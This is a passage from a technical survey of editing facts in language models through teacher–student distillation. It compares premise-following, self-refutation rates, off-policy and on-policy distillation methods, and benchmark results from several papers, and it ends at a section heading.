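The 50% may not predict how well models handle edits of facts, because the test items are strange. In one item, the premise is that rain makes deserts expand, and the model must judge whether it follows that rain promotes cactus growth. The expected answer is yes, but a careful person could accept the premise and still object that too much rain rots a cactus. The researchers obtained contradictory premises by asking for effects opposite to the expected ones, such as obesity leading to weight loss. Such a premise breaks a general regularity, and it is unclear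 how much else should change with it, whereas "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" changes one location and leaves physics and the rest of geography alone.

The model's age also matters, because GPT-4o came out in 2024 and current models are much better at multi-step reasoning. They may do well on these questions, or more factual training may have made them less likely to answer as if a false premise were true. Anyone planning to edit a model would need to run the test on that model to find out.

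### Where the pull of stored knowledge comes from

To find out why models fail at this, Yamin and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial network of entities and relations. These models learned to combine two stored facts with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned them to answer two-step questions under a new premise. A third of the premises changed the first step, a third changed the second, and a third were irrelevant.

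Suppose a model is asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, and must go from the tower to a city and then from the city to a country. The premise "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" changes the first step, and the model still has to recall that Rome is in Italy. The premise "Paris is in Italy" changes the second step and already contains the answer, so the model can get the question right by copying the premise's last word.

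Early in fine-tuning, the small models learned to repeat the entity named in the premise, which is always correct when the premise changes the second step. They never did well on irrelevant premises, even though these made up a third of the training data. Models trained only on irrelevant premises had nearly perfect accuracy, so the unfamiliar form of the questions wasn't the obstacle. The models could learn to use a premise or to ignore one, but they did not learn when to do each.

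Including questions with premises in the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, raised accuracy to nearly 100% on both relevant and irrelevant premises, but the models learned ordinary facts more slowly. If large models behave the same way, improving the premise or using a different model will probably work better than fine-tuning a weak teacher to follow premises in general.

The small models applied the premise too often, whereas GPT-4o tended to fall back on its stored knowledge. Yamin and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that developers train commercial models so heavily to be factual that the models favour stored knowledge even when prompted to set it aside. Goyal and colleagues similarly argue in *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2025) that instruction fine-tuning can make a model rely less on its context. The results for GPT-J and OPT are also consistent with this,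 since neither had undergone instruction fine-tuning and both applied the new answer to subjects it didn't concern.

If the suspicion is right, the base and chat versions of a model would both be bad teachers, but in different ways. The base version would accept the premise but apply it too widely, while the chat version would leave neighbouring facts unchanged but revert to the old fact. Developers have good reason to want the chat version's behaviour, since users often state falsehoods in their prompts. But the training that protects users from false claims would also interfere with edits, including those that add true news the model hasn't seen.

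Other researchers have tried to reduce the influence of stored facts during generation, by adjusting token probabilities in favour of the context or by switching off some of the model's attention to those facts. An editor could apply such a technique to the teacher alone and train the student on the adjusted probabilities. This would need testing, because strengthening the premise everywhere could easily make the teacher put the Louvre in the wrong place again.

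### Making an unedited model state the new fact

In the experiments so far, a model either used the premise or didn't. The self-refutation rate, which Li and colleagues used to compare their students, covers answers that do both. The researchers have another language model judge each answer, and it counts as self-refuting only if three things are true:

- The answer states the new fact as true.
- It then explicitly denies it, with words such as "incorrect".
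- It does not return to the new fact at the end.

An answer that mentions the new fact only to reject it doesn't count, and neither does one that wavers but finally settles on it.

Li and colleagues probe the model in two ways. In a direct query, they ask for the fact and tell the model to think step by step. In an adversarial probe, they ask the model to choose between the old answer and the new one, and also to discuss the subject so that it brings up other information it has stored. For the Eiffel Tower, the model would have to describe the tower and choose between Paris and Rome. They vary the order of the options and of the two requests in case the order affects the answer.

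Let $D$ be the set of edits for which the model states the new fact in reply to direct queries, and $E$ the edits in $D$ for which at least one answer refutes itself. The rate is

$$\text{SRR} = \frac{|E|}{|D|}$$

Restricting the count to $D$ stops a method from getting a good score merely because its edits never took hold.

The researchers then applied the measure to unedited models. They began each answer with "The answer is" followed by the new fact, and let the model continue. Qwen-2.5-7B's continuation denied the new fact for 95.6% of the edits. When the opening gave Austria as the actress Kelly McGillis's country of citizenship, the next sentence was "However, this is incorrect", and the answer concluded that she was American. When the researchers added one of their explanatory news stories to the prompt, the denial rate fell to 6.6%.

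Because one bad answer is enough to condemn an edit, 95.6% doesn't mean that the model took back nearly every answer. If each answer refutes itself with probability $q$, independently of the others, then an edit tested with $n$ prompts fails with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With six prompts, for instance, a $q$ of 41% would give a rate of about 96%, and a $q$ of about 1% would give a rate of about 6%. This is only a rough guide, because real answers to similar prompts aren't independent. The story clearly made a large difference either way.

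Li and colleagues conclude that a model inherently rejects isolated facts, so better algorithms for inserting them can achieve little. They reason that the usual editing methods try to make the new answer as probable as possible, while writing the answer for the model makes it certain without damaging the weights. If the model still denies the fact in this ideal case, they argue, the problem must be that the fact was inserted in isolation.

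A forced opening differs from an ideal edit, although the argument depends on treating it as one. Given a question $x$ and a forced opening $a$, the original model $p_0$ completes the answer with $y$ with probability $p_0(y \mid x, a)$, while an edited model with new weights $\theta'$ does so with probability $p_{\theta'}(y \mid x, a)$. Forcing changes only the text the model continues from, whereas an edit also changes how it continues, and may make "which is why Italian schools organize trips there" more likely than "However, this is incorrect".

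Qwen's answer opened with a false sentence that nothing in the prompt supported, and Qwen corrected it. The experiment shows that a model with unchanged knowledge corrects such an error, but it gives little information about a model whose knowledge an edit has changed.

Li and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They concede that a forced opening doesn't erase the old fact, but cite evidence that ordinary edits don't really erase it either, and instead rely on shallow shortcuts. In an appendix, they soften the conclusion by saying that the test doesn't invalidate every method of editing weights.

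The paper's own measurements of edited models suggest that the comparison is unfair to editing. On counterfactual edits with two-step questions, four weight-editing methods, including MEMIT, left Qwen with self-refutation rates between 26% and 31%, and a fifth, WISE, left it with 74.5%. These rates are bad, but if a weight edit could do no better than force the opening, all five should have been at least 95.6%. This comparison with 95.6% is loose, since the rates for edited models leave out edits that failed on direct queries. Still, changing the weights evidently affects the rest of the answer in a way that forcing the first sentence does not.

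Li and colleagues attribute the fall to 6.6% to the causal explanation, but the story also included the new fact and a statement that the old one was wrong or out of date. A second language model had checked that both were there. The forced test without the story had no premise at all, so the drop may largely come from having the new fact in the prompt. To isolate the effect of the explanation, one would need to force the same opening with only "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in the prompt, and again with a sentence adding that it is no longer in Paris. Li and colleagues report neither test for unedited models.

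Student models trained on a full story did much better than those trained on a bare fact, which is better evidence for using stories as premises. But the stories both gave a cause for the change and explicitly said the old answer no longer held, so the comparison doesn't show which of these produced the improvement.

### Choosing the wording of a premise

In practice, an editor doesn't need to know which part of the story works and can include all of it. The teacher then has little reason to point out a mistake, because the story already accounts for the old answer. Li and colleagues also told their article writer to identify the subject clearly, which is sensible for any premise.

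A story may not make clear to the teacher which facts the edit leaves unchanged. The self-refutation rate doesn't measure this problem, because every probe asks about the edited fact. The results on GPT-J and OPT suggest that an article about moving the Eiffel Tower should also mention that the Louvre and Notre-Dame are still in Paris, or be followed by some retain examples. The teacher that Snell and colleagues used had similar help but was still weak on neighbouring facts, so an editor should also test such additions.

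Testing at this stage takes little compute because it needs no training. An editor can start with a premise that states only the new fact, then add a statement that the old answer no longer holds, the cause of the change, and the retain examples, one at a time. The teacher should get the same questions under each version, including some whose answers aren't in the premise. For example, if the premise is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", a model that only copies will fail to answer "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" The editor should also ask about neighbouring landmarks, test the fact in reverse where possible, and request long responses to prompts that offer the old answer.

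The tests should use the actual edit, or others that conflict as strongly with what the model has stored. Li and colleagues also used MQuAKE-T, a set of real changes such as new heads of government. Unedited Qwen already answered 60.8% of the two-step questions correctly, probably because its training text was recent enough to contain many of the "new" facts. A teacher that does well on such a set may not have had to override any stored facts.

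## Generating questions and matching the teacher's answers

Once the teacher answers well with the premise in its prompt, the editor needs text on which to train the student. In off-policy distillation, a model writes this text in advance, and training then adjusts the student until its probabilities for each next token are close to the teacher's. (In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself during training.)

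### The algorithm

Padmanabhan and colleagues edit one entity at a time, such as ChatGPT, and use a single sentence defining it as the premise. Their procedure has six steps:

1. A generator, which can be the model itself or a stronger one, reads the definition and writes several continuations of it. These form the transfer set.
2. The editor makes two copies of the original model. One becomes the student. The other is the teacher, and its weights stay fixed.
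3. The teacher reads the definition followed by one continuation, and outputs its probabilities for the next token at each position.
4. The student reads the same continuation without the definition and does the same.
5. A program finds where the entity's name ends in the continuation. For each token after that point, it computes the KL divergence from teacher to student. It averages these values and changes the student's weights to lower the average.
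6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat a set number of times before training moves on to the next continuation.

Neither the teacher nor the student writes anything during training. Both read a finished text, and one pass through the network gives the probabilities at every position. For a definition $d$ and a continuation $c$ of $n$ tokens, in which the name ends at token $\ell$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n-\ell}\sum_{j=\ell+1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid d, c_{<j}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid c_{<j})\big)$$

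where $c_{<j}$ is the part of the continuation before token $j$.

The sum leaves out the tokens before the entity's name because the student's context doesn't yet show what the text is about. Suppose the premise is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and a continuation begins "Tourists in Rome queue for hours at the Eiffel Tower". After "Tourists in", the teacher gives "Rome" a high probability because the premise is in its context. The student has only "Tourists in", which could begin a sentence about any city. If the loss included this token, the student would learn to write "Rome" after "Tourists in" whatever the subject, and the edit would be less local. This reasoning is plausible, but the ablation experiments don't test it. When a continuation doesn't mention the entity, a program puts the name at the front.

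### One token, worked through

Take the same premise and a training text that begins "The Eiffel Tower is in". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Gradient (student minus teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.89 |
| Paris | 0.08 | 0.95 | +0.87 |
| Other | 0.02 | 0.04 | +0.02 |

The divergence from teacher to student is

$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.01}+0.08\ln\frac{0.08}{0.95}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.04}\approx 4.05-0.20-0.01=3.84$$

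The total is in nats because the logarithms are natural. Nearly all of it comes from "Rome", which has a high probability under the teacher and a probability near zero under the student.

A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_v$ into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Differentiating the divergence with respect to the student's logits gives a simple result:

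$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}}{\partial z_v} = p_{\text{student}}(v) - p_{\text{teacher}}(v)$$

Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient, so the logit for "Rome" rises and the one for "Paris" falls. The updates shrink as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's, and they stop when the student assigns 0.90 to "Rome" and 0.08 to "Paris". Ordinary fine-tuning on the answer "Rome" would keep pushing the probability of "Paris" toward zero.

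For an unrelated text such as "The Great Wall is in", the premise makes no difference, so the teacher and the untrained student both give "China" a probability of, say, 0.97. The divergence and all its gradients are zero, so training on this token leaves the student unchanged.

The answer about the Great Wall can still drift, because the update from "Rome" changes weights that both answers depend on. Training corrects this drift only if the transfer set includes texts like the Great Wall one, because the gradient on such a text becomes nonzero once its answer drifts.

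The example also shows why training on single sampled answers makes the gradients noisy. Suppose the student already matches the teacher exactly. A sampled answer of "Rome" still produces gradients of −0.10, +0.08 and +0.02, and a sampled "Paris" produces +0.90, −0.92 and +0.02. These gradients average out to zero over many samples, but each one still changes the student when no change is needed.

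Padmanabhan and colleagues divide both models' logits by a temperature of 2 before computing probabilities, which flattens the distributions. In the example, the teacher's probabilities become about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10 (treating "other" as one token), so the less likely answers get more weight in the loss.

### Results on new entities

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the method on three base models: GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters), GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) and LLaMA-2 (7 billion). For each entity they used five continuations of at most 40 tokens, written either by the model itself or by GPT-3.5.

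They used two datasets. Entity Inferences, the source of the *Dracula* sentence, has 170 multiple-choice examples about 85 entities. Entity Cloze by Date, or ECBD, has 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, each missing a phrase, about 153 entities that date from 2022 or later. One sentence says the authorities list the cause of the Mosquito Fire, a Californian wildfire, as under "investigation", and the model has to predict that last word. ECBD is the harder test, since the definition contains the answer in only 29 of its 1,000 examples, compared with 92 of the 170 in Entity Inferences.

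The score on ECBD is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token of the missing phrase. A perplexity of 31 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The models split text into different tokens, so only figures within a column are comparable.

| Method | GPT-Neo | GPT2-XL | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
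| No edit | 31.0 | 32.9 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 28.5 | 30.0 | 9.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition and GPT-3.5's continuations | 28.9 | 30.6 | 8.9 |
| MEND | 35.2 | – | – |
| MEMIT | – | 32.6 | – |
| Distillation, model's own continuations | 26.0 | 27.6 | 8.0 |
| Distillation, GPT-3.5's continuations | 25.3 | 26.8 | 7.8 |
| Definition in the prompt, no training | 21.9 | 24.0 | 7.2 |

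Distillation did better than every other way of changing the weights on all three models. MEND made the predictions worse, and MEMIT hardly changed them. Perplexity on unrelated sentences fell by 0.2 to 0.5 after distillation, and the students may have learned a little about the style of Wikipedia. This effect is too small to explain the main result.

With GPT-3.5's continuations, the students achieved between 57% and 69% of the improvement that came from putting the definition in the prompt. The model's own continuations gave at least three quarters of the improvement that GPT-3.5's gave, so someone editing a model doesn't need a stronger one to write the transfer set.

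The choice of generator mattered more on Entity Inferences. With distillation, GPT2-XL reached 65.3% accuracy using GPT-3.5's continuations and 58.2% using its own, while plain fine-tuning on the definition reached 62.9%. But fine-tuning lowered GPT2-XL's accuracy on questions about other entities by 8.8 points, compared with 1.5 points for distillation on its own text. On GPT-Neo, fine-tuning on both the definition and GPT-3.5's continuations was slightly more accurate than distillation (66.5% versus 65.9%), but it lowered accuracy on other entities by 5.3 points, compared with 1.6 for distillation.

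### Why bad training text still works

The small models' continuations were often poor. The definition of NewJeans described it as a South Korean girl group formed by the company ADOR, but GPT-Neo generated a continuation in which two other companies had formed the group in 2013. For Intel Arc, a brand of graphics processors, LLaMA-2 generated a web page footer with a last-modified date.

Such text can still be useful because the student doesn't learn to write it. The continuation only supplies the positions where the program compares the two models, while the information about the entity comes from the teacher's probabilities. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo by replacing the definition or the continuations with those of other entities.

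| Definition the teacher read | Continuations | ECBD perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (no edit) | None | 31.0 |
| Another entity's | The right entity's | 33.6 |
| The right one | Other entities' | 28.9 |
| The right one | Other entities', with the right name in front | 26.7 |
| The right one | The right entity's | 25.3 |

With the wrong definition, the student ended up worse than the unedited model, even though it trained on sentences about the right entity. Sentences about other things, with the entity's name added in front, still gave three quarters of the full improvement when the definition was right. So the information must come mostly from the definition.

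In an analysis of individual tokens, the definition raised the probability of words copied from it the most. It also raised the probability of some words that merely follow from it. For example, a mention of Bangladesh made "Dhaka" easier to predict. The probability of the unrelated word "asset" barely changed. Distillation teaches consequences token by token, so it can teach a consequence only if the text has a position where that consequence affects the prediction. Varied continuations help because they provide more of these positions. Ten different continuations, used once each, gave a perplexity of 23.5, while one continuation used ten times gave 25.3. Two different continuations were enough for most of the gain, and using more than five added little.

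### Results on facts that contradict old ones

Distillation did much worse when Padmanabhan and colleagues used it to replace old knowledge with 150 false statements from CounterFact. After distillation, GPT2-XL preferred the new answer for 79.3% of the edited statements and 68.0% of their paraphrases, compared with 100% and 95.3% after editing with ROME.

The test for neighbouring subjects was stricter than the original benchmark's because it placed the edit in front of the question: "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". The distilled model kept the true answer in 22.8% of cases, ROME in 13.8% and the unedited model in 53.7%. The unedited model's score also applies to a teacher whose premise is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", since that teacher receives exactly this text. It would already get almost half of the neighbours wrong. The distilled model's much lower score is harder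 to interpret, because that model receives the edit in training and again in the prompt.

The researchers suggest that distilling blatantly false statements may damage other facts more than distilling true statements about new things does. This is consistent with the teacher's weakness, but they didn't separate the two explanations.

Snell and colleagues did report scores for both teacher and student in their earlier experiment on CounterFact. Their prompted model, TK-Instruct, also wrote the training inputs after seeing a few example inputs. To save memory, the researchers approximated the teacher's distribution at each position with 100 tokens sampled from it. In the Eiffel Tower example, this would give roughly 90 draws of "Rome", 8 of "Paris" and 2 of other tokens. The scores below are the percentage of tests in which a model preferred the correct answer.

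| Model | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| TK-Instruct, unedited | 34 | 80 |
| TK-Instruct, prompted (teacher) | 73 | 58 |
| TK-Instruct, distilled (student) | 79 | 48 |
| GPT-3 with the same prompt | 65 | 75 |
| MEND | 65 | 38 |
| ROME | 89 | 74 |

On neighbouring facts, the teacher scored 22 points below the unedited model, even though its prompt told it to leave unrelated facts alone. The student scored 32 points below the unedited model. The additional 10-point drop arose during distillation, though with only 34 edits, some of it could be chance.

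Snell and colleagues expect better teachers to solve most of this problem, and cite GPT-3's score of 75 on neighbouring facts. They couldn't distil GPT-3 because OpenAI's interface didn't allow it. But on paraphrases, GPT-3's probability for the new answer averaged only 3 points above that for the old one, compared with 29 points for TK-Instruct. Some of its success with neighbouring facts may come from the premise influencing it less. The researchers also caution that the table isn't a fair comparison with ROME and MEND, since distillation used far more computation.

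### Questions and answers about documents

A continuation of a one-sentence definition mostly stays close to that sentence. For longer documents, *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2025) uses questions and answers as the transfer set. A model generates questions about a document, then answers them with the document in its context. The teacher is given the document along with each question and answer, while the student is given the same text without the document. The loss is again the average KL divergence, here over the answer tokens. The question comes before the answer and, like the entity's name, indicates what the answer is about.

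This works only if the question makes sense without the document. Suppose two documents are about footballers and a training question asks "How many goals did he score?" The teacher can see who "he" is but the student can't, and the best the student can do is to average the teacher's answers. For a question $q$ that fits several documents $c$, the expected loss on an answer token $a$ splits into two parts:

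$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[D_{KL}(p_0(\cdot \mid c,q)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q))\big] = I(c;a \mid q) + D_{KL}\big(\bar{p}_0(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

Here $\bar{p}_0$ is the teacher's distribution averaged over the documents, and $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the document reveals about the answer. Training can remove the second term but not the first. Kujanpää and colleagues give the identity without the second term, which is correct only once the student matches $\bar{p}_0$. If the question names the player, only one document fits and the first term is zero.

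The editor also has to choose the sampling temperature. Kujanpää and colleagues sampled questions and answers at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely tokens more common, so the questions vary more and the answers contain occasional mistakes. They argue that the mistakes do no harm because the answer is only text for the teacher and student to read. If it goes wrong halfway, the teacher's probabilities show how to continue from there, and the student learns to recover. When they sampled answers at 0.25 instead, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Fine-tuning, by contrast, did worse with answers sampled at the higher temperature, because it treats every token as correct.

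The main test used about 200 documents from each of four sources, with 1,000 questions per source. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama-3-8B answered correctly, as graded by another copy of the model.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.1 | 61.2 | 38.2 | 20.8 |
| Training on the documents' text | 39.5 | 63.1 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
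| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 69.8 |
| Distillation on questions and answers | 86.1 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 79.5 |
| Retrieved documents in the prompt | 86.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 78.6 |

The student nearly matched a model that looks up seven documents for every question, and the gap was much smaller than the one Padmanabhan and colleagues found. The comparison isn't exact, because the lookup sometimes finds the wrong documents, while Padmanabhan and colleagues always gave their prompted models the right definition. The papers also used very different amounts of training text. Kujanpää and colleagues generated 30 training questions for every test question, so their transfer set probably covered most of what the test asked. Distillation still used the questions efficiently, since fine-tuning needed about ten times as many to match what distillation achieved with 20.

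On HotpotQA, where answers combine information from several documents, the gap was larger. Distillation reached 73.7% with up to 100 training questions per test question, compared with 68.9% for fine-tuning and 79.5% for the untrained model with retrieved documents.

A larger teacher usually didn't help. When Llama-3-70B wrote the answers and supplied the probabilities, the 8-billion-parameter student did worse on three of the four sources than when it was its own teacher. The researchers think the student then uses its training to imitate another model's style. The exception was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which wrote poor training data and gained from a larger model's answers, though it still supplied the probabilities itself.

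To reduce drift directly, Kujanpää and colleagues also filled half of each training batch with general instructions and responses unrelated to the documents. On these examples, the student had to match the original model with no document in either prompt. They serve the same purpose as the text about the Great Wall in the worked example, but for the whole model. The original model averaged 38.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Fine-tuning lowered this to 31.9% and distillation alone to 34.0%, while distillation with the added examples lowered it only to 37.2%. The added examples lowered scores on the questions about the documents by about one point or less.

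The documents contained details the model didn't know, so it didn't have to give up an old belief to learn them. These results therefore provide little evidence about edits that replace a belief, such as changing where the model thinks the Eiffel Tower is.

### Questions that use the new fact along the way

Questions about a document can still train a student to do little more than repeat it. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, changed the questions so that the new fact is a step towards the answer. Suppose the new fact is that Robert Sterling now runs McDonald's:

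1. Another language model, Gemini 3, writes a short background story about the change.
2. The unedited model suggests things it already knows about the company, such as its slogan.
3. It combines these with the new fact into a question: "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"
4. A filter removes questions that a model could answer without the new fact.
5. The teacher answers with the story in its prompt, and the student learns to match it by the usual KL loss.

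In a small departure from the standard procedure, the student also sees the story in a random tenth of the training examples.

For the most useful comparison, Gao and colleagues trained another student in the same way but only on direct questions, such as who runs McDonald's. They also varied whether the student had to reproduce only the teacher's final answer or its written reasoning as well. The table gives Qwen3-32B's accuracy on questions that require the new fact as a step in the reasoning. FictBio contains realistic changes, such as new company heads, while MQuAKE-CF contains false and often absurd ones, such as Swedish becoming the official language of Japan.

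| Training | FictBio, immediate answer | MQuAKE-CF, immediate answer | FictBio, after reasoning | MQuAKE-CF, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, direct questions | 86.5 | 23.7 | 83.5 | 27.1 |
| Distillation, direct questions, answers only | 88.7 | 36.0 | 92.0 | 41.8 |
| Distillation, direct questions, with reasoning | – | – | 44.4 | 60.8 |
| Distillation, multi-step questions, answers only | 93.8 | 89.0 | 94.4 | 43.6 |
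| Distillation, multi-step questions, with reasoning | – | – | 89.8 | 83.0 |

Training on direct questions gave nearly perfect recall of the edited facts in MQuAKE-CF, but a score of only 36.0% on questions that use those facts. Multi-step training raised this score to 89.0%. Part of the gain could have come from practice with the form of the questions, so the researchers reworded the test questions into patterns that the training hadn't used, and scores hardly changed.

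Multi-step training also did less damage to neighbouring facts in MQuAKE-CF. When the model answered immediately, accuracy on these facts was 83.3% after multi-step training, compared with 61.2% after training on direct questions and 96.5% before any edit. This may be because multi-step questions require the student to use facts that must stay the same, such as the company's slogan. Gao and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they still saw students apply a new fact where it didn't belong.

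The fall from 89.0% to 43.6% is the most worrying result in the table. A student trained only on final answers could use the false facts when it answered immediately, but failed to use many of them when it reasoned aloud. In one case, the model produced the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, then labelled it fictional in its reasoning and reverted to the old answer. This closely resembles the self-refutation that Li and colleagues measured. Training on the teacher's reasoning mostly prevented it, presumably because the student had practised reasoning from the false fact. Llama 3.1-70B, which doesn't produce such long reasoning, fell only from 84.8% to 78.3% when trained on answers alone.

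Training on the teacher's reasoning made the student worse at the realistic changes. On FictBio questions that combine two or three new facts, the student scored 99.0% after training on answers alone and 58.3% after training on reasoning too. It had picked up intermediate steps from the teacher's reasoning and repeated them where they didn't apply. Training on answers alone is therefore enough for adding plausible news, but if the edit contradicts established facts and the model will reason aloud in use, it needs training on the reasoning as well.

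Scores also fell substantially when the premise was bare facts without the story, most of all for students trained on the teacher's reasoning. Some of that reasoning included remarks that the user's fact conflicted with the real world but that the teacher had to go along with it. The student then treated the fact as something a user had supplied for a particular question. This is direct evidence that distillation passes on a teacher's reservations, even when the premise is an assertion.

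## Training on the edited model's own answers

A student that matches its teacher on a prepared transfer set can still go wrong in use, when it has to continue its own text. For example, the student might write "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Gustave Eiffel's company built it for the 1889 World's Fair in". If the transfer set contains nothing like this, the student hasn't been trained on what comes next. It falls back on its old knowledge and writes "Paris", and in the next sentence it may conclude that the tower is in Paris after all. This problem is called exposure bias. It arises because the student trains on text it didn't write, so it doesn't encounter its own mistakes until it is in use.

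Small errors can then add up quickly. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a 2011 result about machines that learn by imitating an expert. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step on the expert's path, its total error over $T$ steps can grow as fast as $\epsilon T^2$ in the worst case. For example, a student that errs once in 1,000 tokens and never recovers writes about five bad tokens, on average, in a 100-token answer, compared with 0.1 for a student that recovers immediately.

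On-policy distillation gives the student practice at recovering, by training it on answers that it writes itself.

### The on-policy loop

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The student answers a question without the premise in its prompt, exactly as it will in use.
2. The teacher reads the premise, the question and the student's answer, and outputs its probabilities for the next token at every position. It writes nothing itself.
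3. A program compares the two models' probabilities at each position and changes the student's weights to bring it closer to the teacher.

The changed student then answers the next questions, so the training text changes along with the student. For a premise $c$, a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

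The comparison at each token is the same as in off-policy distillation. Only the source of $y$ differs.

The student doesn't have to write "Rome" to learn it. If it writes "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", the teacher still gives "Rome" a high probability where the student wrote "Paris", and the loss raises the student's probability of "Rome" there. But the student must reach a position where the new fact matters, which is a serious difficulty for longer facts.

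The teacher also has to guide answers that begin with a mistake, and Song and Zheng note that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance after a wrong opening. If the student has already written "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris, on the", the teacher may favour "Champ de Mars" simply because it fits the sentence.

Strictly, the gradient of this loss should include the effect of early tokens on the text that follows. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a gradient estimator that includes this effect and found no measurable gain. They got their best results by treating the sampled answer as fixed and comparing the full distributions at each position. Sampling several answers per question made almost no difference, so they used one.

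### Forward and reverse KL

The loss above uses the forward divergence, from teacher to student, but some methods use the reverse. Both are minimized when the student matches the teacher, though training approaches that match differently.

Take again the invented probabilities for the token after "The Eiffel Tower is in". The forward divergence was 3.84 nats, almost all of it from "Rome". The reverse divergence is

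$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.90}+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.08}+0.04\ln\frac{0.04}{0.02}\approx 2.33$$

and comes almost entirely from "Paris", which the student favours and the teacher doesn't. The gradients with respect to the student's logits also differ:

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.89 | −0.07 |
| Paris | 0.08 | 0.95 | +0.87 | +0.13 |
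| Other | 0.02 | 0.04 | +0.02 | −0.07 |

Both divergences raise "Rome" and lower "Paris", but the reverse divergence raises "Rome" only about a thirteenth as much, and at first it raises the other tokens almost as much as "Rome". Song and Zheng describe a similar weakness in methods that score only the token the student wrote. These methods lower the probability of a bad token without identifying a good replacement. This matters for edits because the new answer usually starts with a probability near zero.

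In practice, the difference between the forward and reverse divergences can be small. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method from the reverse divergence but found that the forward divergence worked best. Li and colleagues got almost the same accuracy from both on two-step questions. On LLaMA, forward scored 67.0% and reverse 68.3%, while on Qwen, forward scored 75.3% and reverse 73.5%. However, their student models had already had some ordinary training on the new answer, which probably removed most of the problem before the comparison.

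### Fixed and moving teachers

The teacher can keep the original weights throughout, or it can change as the student learns. Shenfeld and colleagues compared three options. A frozen teacher gave stable training but worse final results, which they attribute to its failure to reflect what the student had learned. Using the current student as its own teacher made training unstable, because small random changes in the student fed back into its targets and grew. The best option was a teacher whose weights $\phi$ follow the student's weights $\theta$ slowly:

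$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\phi$$

With a small $\alpha$, the teacher is a running average of recent students.

During an edit, a frozen teacher still gives the original model's answers to unrelated questions, so it corrects the student if it drifts on them, whereas a moving teacher can drift with the student. These experiments don't measure that advantage. Li and colleagues kept their teacher frozen.

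*In-Context Editing* sits between off-policy and on-policy training, and its teacher moves at every step. The method samples text from the current model with the premise, the question and the correct new answer in view. It then trains the same model to write the answer and the sampled text without the premise. This combines two losses, ordinary fine-tuning on the new answer and

$$D_{KL}\big(p_{\theta_s}(y \mid c, x) \,\|\, p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

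where $\theta_s$ are the weights at the current step, which stay fixed while the method computes the update. The text is therefore fresh and in the model's current style. But the model writes it with the premise in view, so it doesn't show the mistakes that the model makes without one.

Training aims to make the model answer the same way with and without the premise. A model that ignored every premise would also do this, which is one reason the fine-tuning loss is necessary. Sampling with the premise is also necessary. *In-Context Editing* proves that if the model samples its continuations without the premise, the loss reduces to ordinary fine-tuning, because the model is then compared with itself.

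The method's ablation on Llama-2-7B tests the moving teacher and the premise separately. Its portability score covers both rephrased and logically related questions.

| Model that writes the text | Premise in view | Portability, ZsRE | Locality, ZsRE | Portability, WikiData counterfactuals | Locality, WikiData counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Yes | 55.5 | 57.0 | 73.5 | 45.9 |
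| Current | No | 46.0 | 55.4 | 67.3 | 44.4 |
| Original | Yes | 53.3 | 62.9 | 70.1 | 50.1 |
| Original | No | 53.8 | 65.6 | 69.9 | 55.1 |

Although the method is built around the premise, the premise made almost no difference to portability and lowered locality when the original model wrote the text. The full method had the best portability, but it was only 2 to 4 points above the last row, and its locality was about 9 points lower. Its portability was only 1 to 2 points higher than that of the best rival that trains on the answer alone, though its locality was 3 to 5 points higher on the three datasets that measured both.

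*In-Context Editing* also reports that a moving teacher produces much more natural text, as measured by a perplexity ratio. But on ZsRE the ratio was 15.5 when the two losses had equal weight, 281 when the weight on the second loss fell to 0.8, and 324 when it rose to 1.2. A smooth trade-off shouldn't have such a sharp dip at one value, so the improvement in naturalness may depend on details of the implementation.

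### CODE: a supervised start, then on-policy training

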